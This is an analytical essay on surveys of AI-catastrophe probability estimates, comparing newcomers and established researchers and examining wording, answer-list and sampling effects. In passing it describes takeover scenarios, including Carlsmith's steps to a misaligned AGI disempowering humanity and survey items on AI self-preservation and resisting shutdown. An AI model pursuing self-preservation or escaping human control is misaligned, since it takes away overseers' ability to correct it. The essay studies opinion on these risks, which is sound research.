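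On questions about percentages, an average of 62% of people shown the list of higher answers gave an answer above the cutoff, against 14% of those shown the list of lower answers. On simpler questions about absolute amounts, such as hours of television, the figures were 52% and 38%. Bless and colleagues favour the explanation that people assume the middle of a list represents what is usual, and rely on this more when the answer is hard to work out. They advise researchers to let people give their own answer instead of choosing from a list, especially when the question is complex.

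The probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the share of leisure time a person spends watching television. Respondents to the 2020 survey were also unsure of their answers about the scenarios, with a median certainty rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant picking answers at random.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect from the 2020 list, though. The lists in the 1992 experiment lumped together much of the range, whereas a researcher who believed 70% could choose 70% on the 2020 list. The middle option on that list was 20%, so if people had simply drifted towards the middle, the median should have been nearer 20%. The list may have pulled some people down from 30%, but it doesn't easily explain why at least half chose 10% or less.

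Bensinger's 22 respondents from named employers other than MIRI had a mean 5 points higher than the earlier survey's and a median 16 points higher. A list of answer options weighted towards low numbers could produce this pattern by lowering the answers of people without a firm view but not those of committed pessimists. Inviting more people from organisations with other priorities could also produce it, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

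Clarke defended the list by arguing that people reason poorly about very small probabilities and do better with options to choose from. That concern is sensible for a question about asteroid strikes, for example, but the lowest answers in Bensinger's survey of people in AI safety were around 2%. The five options below 1% therefore probably helped very few respondents, and they added to the impression that low answers were normal.

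In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described a much larger effect. His institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same group some known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell about 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million. When the institute later removed the lowest examples, several people picked the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular number.

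By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried this on experts. One of its employees expected experts to move less, because most had already settled on a view. If so, a list of low options could lower the answers of newcomers to AI safety more than those of established researchers, since many newcomers have read the arguments but have not yet settled on a number. A survey could then show a seniority gap even if both groups would have given the same answers to an open question.

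MIRI staff account for part of the difference in means between the 2021 publications. The rest probably comes from some mixture of question wording, invitations, the answer list and Bensinger's reputation. These all changed at once, so the data can't separate their effects.

### What a comparison by seniority must hold fixed

A comparison of newcomers with established researchers has to use the same outcome, time limit, cause, condition and answer format for both groups. Each row of the table below gives two answers from the same person or group.

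| What differs | Who answered | Lower answer | Higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Paul Christiano | AI takeover: 22% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future: 46% |
| Time limit | 2020 respondents (median) | Within 50 years: 5% | At any time: 10% |
| Cause | Bensinger's respondents (median) | Too little technical safety research: 20% | AI not doing what its deployers intended: 30% |
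| Condition | 2020 respondents (median) | No condition: 10% | No further work by the movements closest to the field: 25% |
| Answer format | Members of the public (median) | "1 in X", after examples: 1 in 30 million | A percentage: 2% |

If newcomers had answered the version that produced the higher estimate in any row, and established researchers the version that produced the lower one, newcomers would have looked more worried even if both groups held identical views. Swapping the versions would have made newcomers look calmer. In the time-limit row, a fellowship that asks its participants about catastrophe "ever" and compares their answers with senior researchers' 50-year estimates could report that newcomers are twice as pessimistic.

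Comparisons between groups can mislead even when everyone answers the same question. Two researchers may both put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 20%, but one expects any catastrophe to come by 2050 and the other thinks half the risk lies after 2100. Asked about the risk up to 2100, the first would say 20% and the second 10%. If newcomers tend to expect faster progress than people who joined ten years ago, that question will show a seniority gap in catastrophe estimates even if the two groups disagree only about timing. A gap can also appear when a question doesn't specify how much safety work will happen, because newcomers and veterans may assume different amounts.

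Researchers usually deal with the effects of wording and answer scales by deliberately varying the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which random subsets of respondents received different versions of many questions, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that framing affected the answers to all of its prediction questions. A survey of AI safety researchers could randomly assign each version of a question to half the newcomers and half the established researchers. If the gap between the two groups' estimates is about the same on both versions, the choice between those versions isn't producing it.

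Such a design needs more people than most surveys of the field have had. Splitting 40 newcomers in two leaves 20 for each version, so one or two extreme answers could distort the mean. A small survey might do better to ask everyone both versions, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did with their time limit, and accept that the first answer may influence the second. Think-aloud calls like those Clarke describes would also help if the testers included both newcomers and veterans, because they could show whether the two groups understand "existential catastrophe" the same way before anyone compares their estimates.

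## Estimates by seniority and years in the field

No survey appears to have published catastrophe estimates broken down by years of work in AI safety. Such a survey would be the easiest way to compare newcomers' and established researchers' answers to the same question. The closest surveys group respondents by self-rated expertise or by how much they had already read, or cover only leaders.

### Self-rated experts in October 2022

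On 9 October 2022, Froolow (2022) asked forum readers interested in AI risk to fill in a ten-minute questionnaire, in *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*. Forty-two people responded, and five asked to stay out of the public data, which leaves 37. Froolow is the username of Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and then used the answers to build a model of the risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

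Of those 37, 62% came from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Another 22% came from the Effective Altruism Forum and 16% from LessWrong. The respondents were therefore mostly interested readers, many of whom may never have worked on AI safety. Four called themselves experts and seven marginally expert. Counting both groups as experts gives 11 experts and 26 others.

Respondents estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The average was 42% overall and 52% among the experts, so the other 26 people must have averaged about 38%. The experts were more worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers copied Yudkowsky and became more moderate as they learned.

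An average of 38% is compatible with a few of the 26 non-experts being copiers. If three of them had answered 95%, the other 23 would have averaged about 30%, much like a wider field with no copiers.

In this sample, the experts had followed AI risk for less time on average than the non-experts, with means of 6.2 and 7.6 years. This is because of three respondents who had been interested for 40, 39 and 24 years but did not claim to be experts. Without them, the non-experts' mean falls to 4.2 years. The median for the whole sample was five years, so the typical respondent was not a newcomer by a two-year cut-off. These figures measure years of interest, which could include years spent only reading about AI risk in spare time.

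The published results don't relate years of interest to catastrophe estimates. A reader could do so using the public raw answers, but the three people with decades of interest would largely determine the slope of any straight line fitted through 37 points.

### How much of the gap could be chance

With groups this small, a 14-point gap may mean nothing. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, close to the 24 points found among AI safety leaders in 2026. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone typically produces, is then

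25 × √(1/11 + 1/26) ≈ 9 points.

The observed gap of 14 points is about 1.6 times its standard error. If the two groups held identical views, random sampling would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from experts being 4 points less worried than the others to 32 points more worried.

That interval is too wide to establish that experts worry more. It is better evidence that non-experts are not much more pessimistic than experts, since these results would be rare if that gap were 10 or 15 points. Even that conclusion assumes that the 37 people resemble a random sample of some larger group, but they had responded to an open invitation.

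The same reasoning shows how large a better survey would need to be. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the survey's "power") and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, each group then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² people. With a standard deviation of 25 points, this gives:

| True gap between the groups' means | People needed in each group |
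|---|---|
| 5 points | 392 |
| 10 points | 98 |
| 15 points | 44 |
| 20 points | 25 |
| 25 points | 16 |

The 2022 survey compared 11 experts with 26 others, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between them only if it was at least about 25 points. Bensinger could detect a difference between MIRI and other employers with just five MIRI respondents because that difference was about 50 points. There is no good reason to expect seniority to matter as much, and detecting a 10-point gap would require nearly 200 people, half of them newcomers.

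### A narrower question and a wider gap

Bates used all 42 responses, including 14 from experts, and focused mainly on a narrower outcome, a catastrophe from AGI that is out of human control. This excludes AGI that does exactly what a malicious person tells it to do. Respondents gave probabilities for the whole outcome and for six steps leading up to it. Bates averaged the step probabilities and multiplied them together for a second estimate.

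The steps come from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In Bates's version, the steps are that people have strong incentives to build AGI; that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task; that it gains access to something that lets it do a lot of damage; that its power grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly everyone; and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

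| Outcome if someone invents AGI | Respondents | All | Experts | Others (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI catastrophe | 37 | 42% | 52% | 38% |
| Out-of-control catastrophe, asked directly | 42 | 23% | 39% | 15% |
| Out-of-control catastrophe, from the six steps | 42 | 19% | 30% | 14% |

Experts and others differ by 24 points on the direct question about out-of-control AGI. The standard error is about 8 points, so chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Part of the increase from 14 points reflects a disagreement about causes. Experts thought that 73% of catastrophes would involve out-of-control AI, compared with 56% for the sample as a whole.

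In the public data, multiplying the estimates for each step gives 22% for everyone and 29% for experts, roughly half the direct estimates of 42% and 52%. Most of this gap arises because the steps leave out deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show that people exaggerate the risk when they answer in one go or that breaking the problem into steps corrects them. When both methods cover only out-of-control AGI, the overall average is 23% for direct estimates and 19% for the steps, and the experts' averages are 39% and 30%.

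Experts and non-experts gave similar estimates for most of the steps. The exception was whether a misaligned AGI with access to something powerful would go on to disempower humanity, which experts put at 76% on average and non-experts at about 48%. Bates attributes almost all of the difference in the final result to this step, though giving the experts the lower figure would remove about 11 of the 15 points between the two groups.

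At least one respondent had trouble with the wording of that step. Thomas Kwa, commenting under Froolow's request, had answered 70% but put more than 80% on a "sufficiently capable" misaligned AI disempowering humanity. His answer was lower because the first AGI might be too weak to do so, and a later system might do it instead. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk will notice more of these distinctions, so the two groups may have been answering slightly different questions.

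The experts' figures for this step are also inconsistent. Their average was 63.7% in the public data and reportedly rose to 75.9% when the experts who had asked to be left out of that data were included. Adding those three people to the other 11 would have raised the average to only 71.5% even if all three had answered 100%. Either one of the numbers is a mistake or they are not both plain averages of these people's answers. The other expert averages could have the same problem, so the 24-point gap is less certain than its standard error suggests.

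Bates admits other flaws, including that respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant. The survey also did not tell them to assume that no other disaster would come first, which probably made the answers slightly too high. If the experts really were more worried, Bates thinks selection explains it, because only people who find AI very worrying would spend the time needed to become expert. That is plausible, but the answers would have been the same if the experts had become more worried as they learned.

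The essay's headline figure is much lower, at 1.6%. Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, a kind of average that very low values pull down sharply. Because each result mixes answers from several people, 1.6% may not be close to what any respondent believed, and it isn't comparable to an individual newcomer's or veteran's estimate. About half of the results were below 3% when everyone's answers were used, compared with roughly 35–40% when only the experts' were, so the experts still appear more worried.

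### How much people already know

Knowledge of the arguments about AI risk is another proxy for experience, and it can differ greatly from experience in AI generally. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academic researchers. Many knew little about safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

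On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so several were probably fairly new to the field. Academics who had published in machine learning for years were much less concerned than these fellows, but that difference is between two fields, so it isn't evidence that people become less concerned as they gain experience in AI safety.

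Field's ratings also don't translate into probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) does report probabilities, from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. At the event, which took about an hour, MIRI's Nate Soares presented the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

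Participants estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges. Beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and estimates were not significantly related to how much people had already heard or read about the subject. A weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 89, but there was no sign of a large one.

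The talk changed that:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If each group started near the overall mean of about 50%, the people who knew a little would have finished at about 62% and the self-described experts at about 46%. A 16-point gap would then have opened in an hour. The 2022 survey found a 14-point gap in the opposite direction, with experts giving higher estimates than non-experts.

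Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the apparent fall in their estimates could easily be chance. The rise among people with less background is much harder to dismiss as chance, although some of them may have felt that a higher answer was expected right after the talk. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so the increase may have faded within days.

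Few of these people were likely to be starting careers in AI safety, and all of them had chosen to attend a lecture about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about when newcomers are surveyed. If a fellowship surveyed its participants on the evening after a pessimistic guest lecture, their estimates might be well above those of senior researchers, but the gap might be gone a month later.

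### Leaders in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly.

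The leaders' median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster was at 50% and above, and nine people (15%) answered 70% or more. A small minority of leaders were therefore about as pessimistic as MIRI's staff had been in 2021, but none was as close to certain as Yudkowsky.

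The question did not require AI to be the cause. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to cause and worried mostly about indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Leaders with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different numbers.

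The 2100 deadline probably mattered less, since nearly three-quarters of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of AGI by 2035, which would leave 65 years for a catastrophe to occur. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation.

### The dispute over the summit's sample

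The organisers described respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities. A critic replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the summit had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic added that attendees had read memos by prominent members of that cluster before being polled, and that the results looked like agreement among the field's leaders.

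An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured a particular outlook, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, and that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos. But the organiser said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably completed the survey before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

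The complaint about memos applies more strongly to other parts of the survey. The memos argued for more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that work. The memos could also have raised estimates of permanent disempowerment, but they seem unlikely to have moved the median far from 25%.

The choice of attendees is a bigger problem. Another commenter said the main cluster leaves out five groups with distinct outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

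Adding the missing people could move the results either way. Ten more leaders who answered 90% would raise the mean from 34% to 42%, whereas ten academics who answered 5% would lower it to 30%. The median would change less, moving from the 30th of the 59 current answers, in ascending order, to the 35th or the 25th. About a quarter is therefore a reasonable summary of what the summit's leaders think, but the mean depends heavily on whom the organisers invited.

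The same commenter also objected that only a few people in each group really shape its thinking, and that surveying a gathering as large as the summit averages their answers with those of many others. This objection matters more for a comparison by seniority. The published results don't separate the most influential attendees from the rest, so they can't show whether those attendees were more pessimistic.

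An earlier set of interviews, *Big Picture AI Safety*, captures more of the disagreement among senior people. It covers 17 AI safety experts, interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 and chosen partly for seniority and partly for diversity of opinion. The interviewer asked for their independent impressions, so deference should have affected their answers less than it does in most surveys.

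Seven of the interviewees accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more concerned about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Many interviewees had little confidence in their own numbers or thought the question unhelpful. The interviewer approached some MIRI staff, but none took part, so the most pessimistic end of the field is missing.

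### Comparing leaders with newcomers

The summit's mean of 34% is close to the 38% for non-experts in 2022, but this could be a coincidence and doesn't show that leaders and outsiders roughly agree. The non-experts answered a different question, estimating the risk from AI alone, with no deadline and assuming that someone invents AGI. They also answered more than three years earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, and most of them were blog readers who may have had no plans to join the field.

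A fellowship could make a much better comparison by asking its own participants the summit's question, word for word. If 59 of them answered, with the same spread as the leaders, the standard error of the gap between the two means would be about 4.5 points. The comparison would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 12 or 13 points. Detecting a 10-point gap with the same reliability would take about 98 people in each group, and it would probably be harder to find enough leaders, since there are far fewer of them. An easier first step would be to use existing answers, such as those from a survey of alignment researchers by the company AE Studio, whose public data anyone could split by time in the field.

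## Estimates by route into the field

Most people come to AI safety through online communities such as LessWrong, through a fellowship or course, or from a career in machine learning. LessWrong readers may have followed Yudkowsky's writing for years before doing any research, while people from machine learning may barely know his name. If newcomers copy the founders' estimates, the effect should be strongest among those from online communities.

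The routes overlap. A person might find LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, take a degree in machine learning and then join a fellowship. A survey that allows only one answer would record just one of these steps.

### Fellowships and courses

Several programmes train people who want to work on AI safety. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, ARENA teaches engineering skills, BlueDot Impact runs online courses, ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge, England, and AI Safety Camp organises part-time research projects. None of them appears to have published its participants' catastrophe estimates, from either the start or the end of a programme. This is a large gap in the evidence, because these participants are the easiest newcomers to find and survey.

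MATS surveys its alumni about their careers and publications. These questions suit a programme that wants to know whether it produces working researchers, but the answers reveal little about what those researchers believe.

A before-and-after poll would be cheap and would need far fewer people than a comparison of separate groups. It measures how much each person's answer changes, and these changes usually vary less than the answers themselves. If the changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 71 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gap between newcomers and established researchers takes nearly 400 people in each group.

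The poll would still not show whether the programme caused the shift. A fellowship lasts weeks or months, and in that time a new model or an alarming news story could change everyone's estimates. For comparison, programmes with more good applicants than places could ask the same question of applicants they narrowly rejected. They would have to ask after announcing their decisions, because applicants might otherwise give the number they think the selectors want.

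Comparing fellows with different mentors would be an even better test of deference. If ten fellows worked with a mentor who says 90% and ten with one who says 15%, and each group's estimates moved towards its mentor's, shared news or reading would not easily explain the pattern. Fellows often choose their mentors, so the organisers would need estimates from before fellows and mentors met. The closest existing fellowship data come from a handful of ERA fellows in Field's survey of AI experts, which didn't ask for probabilities.

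### The LessWrong census

At least some survey data exist for online communities. Scott Alexander, whose blog supplied most of Froolow's respondents, started a regular census of LessWrong readers. Others took it over when he stopped, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*. The census drew 186 responses in 2022 and 558 in 2023, and *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invited readers to a later round.

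About 38% of the 2023 respondents had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, and 28.5% had found LessWrong through his Harry Potter story. Only about 16% worked or studied in AI, so the respondents are mostly the audience from which people enter the field through the online route, and most of them will never join it.

The census has a question about catastrophe, but it is a bad one for this purpose because its wording and label conflict. Respondents had to estimate the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, but the question was labelled "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)". A respondent who thought such a catastrophe 35% likely should have written 65% according to the wording and 35% according to the label.

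The median answer was 65%, the mean was 57.6%, and the middle half of the 493 answers ran from 30% to 80%. Here is what those figures imply under each reading:

| If everyone followed... | Median chance of catastrophe | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question | 35% | 42% | 20–70% |
| the label | 65% | 58% | 30–80% |

Some respondents probably followed the label and others the question. If the true average were 35% and a quarter of respondents followed the label, the published mean would be about 57.5%, almost exactly the actual figure. Many other combinations would fit equally well. A mixture would also spread the answers out, which may partly explain why their standard deviation was 33 points, compared with 24 among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026. The organiser acknowledged that the label and question conflicted, and one reader had asked for a version without the double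 negative.

Joke answers are a much smaller problem. The organiser asked whether Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and only two of 513 people were more or less certain that he is.

Even an unambiguous version of the question would not isolate AI, because it would cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could kill nine people in ten. It would also leave out a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. The census therefore can't show whether LessWrong readers' estimates of AI catastrophe resemble Yudkowsky's. It is evidence against the idea that nearly all of them share his near-certainty, because on either reading of the question at least a quarter put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 30% or less.

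The published results for 2023 don't break the catastrophe question down by occupation or by years in the community, although the sample is large enough to make a comparison useful. A quarter of respondents (roughly 130 people) had been in the community for two years or less, and another quarter had been there for ten years or more. With about 120 usable answers in each group, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points, even with the present spread of 33 points. The same answers could also be split by how much of the Sequences people had read, which is a fairly direct measure of exposure to Yudkowsky. More than 200 people had read nearly everything, and about 145 had read less than a quarter of it or none.

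Respondents can also enter a key that lets the organiser match their answers across years, and 166 people in 2023 had taken an earlier census. Following those people could show whether estimates rise as readers spend time in the community or were already high when they arrived. Nobody appears to have published that analysis for the catastrophe question.

### What machine-learning researchers say

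Far more evidence comes from machine learning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023 among people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and, in 2023, in one journal. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Everyone received a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person also received one of three narrower questions, chosen at random.

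| Outcome (2023) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

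The answers behind the 10% and 5% medians were nearly the same. People like round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. The median is therefore 5% when 47% of respondents say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. That difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size between random groups.

It could also explain an apparent contradiction. The question about losing control of AI received slightly higher answers than the broader question about AI advances, even though loss of control is only one of the ways such advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Alternatively, naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

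On the question about AI advances in general, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Kestin and Soares adapted that question for their audience at Harvard in 2026, whose mean before the event was 50.5%. They suggest several reasons for the gap, including the two and a half years between the surveys, the switch from free answers to a choice of ranges, and an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also suggest self-selection, which probably explains much of the gap. People who attend an evening talk on why superintelligence would kill everyone are much more like LessWrong's readership than like a random sample of conference authors.

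Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts had widened its survey invitations from two conferences to six venues, but researchers who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. So, at least among machine-learning researchers, expecting faster progress doesn't automatically lead to expecting catastrophe.

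The survey also allows a comparison by experience, though in AI research rather than AI safety. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their current field and 48% of those with twenty or more. The median respondent had spent five years in their area, so if roughly half had spent less than that, about 61% of this newer half must have given 5% or more. Newer researchers were therefore slightly more worried, but other measures of seniority show a smaller difference. Respondents with more than 1,000 citations were about as worried as everyone else.

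A fourth survey took place in 2024, but its results do not appear to be out. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked forum readers for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, still describes them as "coming soon".

The 2023 figures may be out of date. That year, 35% of the researchers said that somewhat or much slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions and samples, and researchers can favour a slowdown without expecting catastrophe.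 Still, opinion in machine learning has probably changed over three years of rapid progress.

### What a small conference poll could show

Polling people at a machine-learning conference would be a quick way to get a newer estimate. A hypothetical poll of 21 attendees might give a mean of 20% and a median of 10%, much like the AI Impacts results from 2023.

If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 9% to 31%. That range includes the 2023 average of 16.2%, so the poll would not show that machine-learning researchers had become more pessimistic, but it also would not rule out that their average had almost doubled. One person answering 95% instead of 5% would have raised the mean by more than four points.

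Such a poll would also be a poor way to detect a pessimistic minority. If one attendee in ten gave an estimate as high as Yudkowsky's, a random group of 21 would include none of them about 11% of the time.

A poll of 21 attendees with a median estimate of 10% could rule out some larger claims. At least 11 of the 21 must have said 10% or less. If three-quarters of all attendees privately held estimates above 10%, a random group of 21 would include that many low answers less than one time in a hundred. This calculation assumes that the pollster picks people more or less at random, but people who stop to talk about catastrophe may differ from those who don't.

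### Authors and entrants

The survey figures from machine learning describe the pool from which people move into safety, not the people who have already moved. AI Impacts estimates that few of its respondents belong to the AI safety community, since only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

People who leave an ordinary machine-learning career to work on safety are presumably more worried than the colleagues they leave behind, and the difference could be very large. Suppose a researcher's chance of moving is proportional to their catastrophe estimate, so that someone who says 40% is four times as likely to move as someone who says 10%. The average among those who move is then the original mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 16% and an assumed standard deviation of 20 points, that gives

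16 + 20² ÷ 16 = 41%.

The newcomers' average in this example is two and a half times that of the profession they came from, and higher than the average among AI safety leaders in 2026, even though nobody has changed their mind or deferred to anyone. The assumption is crude, because people also move for money, interest or friends, and each of those would weaken the effect. Even so, if a fellowship's participants from machine learning averaged 40%, that would not be good evidence that LessWrong or Yudkowsky had influenced them.

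### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

Field's survey is useful because people inside and outside AI safety responded to the same statements. Field mostly invited authors from NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, but also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the ERA fellowship. Field was also an ERA fellow, so most of the safety researchers who responded were Field's colleagues.

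Field's survey included fewer safety researchers than its total of 111 respondents suggests. The shares Field gives for each occupation fit 86 people almost exactly: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The average ratings in the safety column are all consistent with seven people. With seven, one person moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would change a safety average by more than half a point.

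These are average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), where AGI means AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
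| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. They differ by more than 1.5 points on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system, and by more than one point on whether present methods can lead to AGI. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become. An academic who thinks current methods cannot lead to AGI can accept most of the argument about dangerous AI and still give a low estimate of catastrophe.

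Field describes two clusters of views, and people who held one belief in a cluster tended to hold the others. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off, and others overstate the risk of catastrophe. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers ought to worry about the risk of catastrophe. People with the tool view generally wanted AGI sooner, whereas most safety researchers wanted it "eventually, but not soon".

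The clusters are patterns of correlation rather than separate camps, and many respondents gave answers typical of both. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 3% but often hears estimates of 50% could consistently hold both views.

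These clusters complicate comparisons of catastrophe estimates by route. A researcher with the tool view may take "AI catastrophe" to mean a dictator with a surveillance system, while one with the agent view may think of a system that escapes human control. One respondent in Field's survey wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". If people from machine learning more often take the tool view and people from LessWrong the agent view, the average answer to a question that leaves the cause open will combine estimates of two different risks.

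### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field's respondents also rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew "a fair amount" about it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which is too low because "heard of it" was a separate answer lower on the scale.) Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

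Field reasonably suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. For example, the standard reply to "just turn it off" is instrumental convergence, which holds that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent being turned off. Someone who has never encountered this reply can hardly have been persuaded by it. The Harvard lecture also supports Field's reading, since estimates rose most among those who knew least beforehand.

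Causation could equally run the other way. People who find AI frightening seek out books and forums about it and pick up the vocabulary there. Someone who heard a summary of the argument ten years ago and thought it silly has no reason to learn terms like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Of the respondents, 77% had at most heard of this term. If this explanation is right, teaching sceptics the terms would leave most of them as sceptical as before.

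A third possibility is that working on AI safety explains both the knowledge and the concern. People who do this work must learn its terms, and they would probably have chosen other work if they weren't worried. Just seven such people could account for most of Field's correlation. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.2, roughly what the published percentages imply. The difference between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.2. There might then be almost no link between knowledge and concern among the academics and engineers, whom Field hopes to reach through better communication.

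In an experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts to read, then asked them to rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance, and no text was clearly more persuasive than the others.

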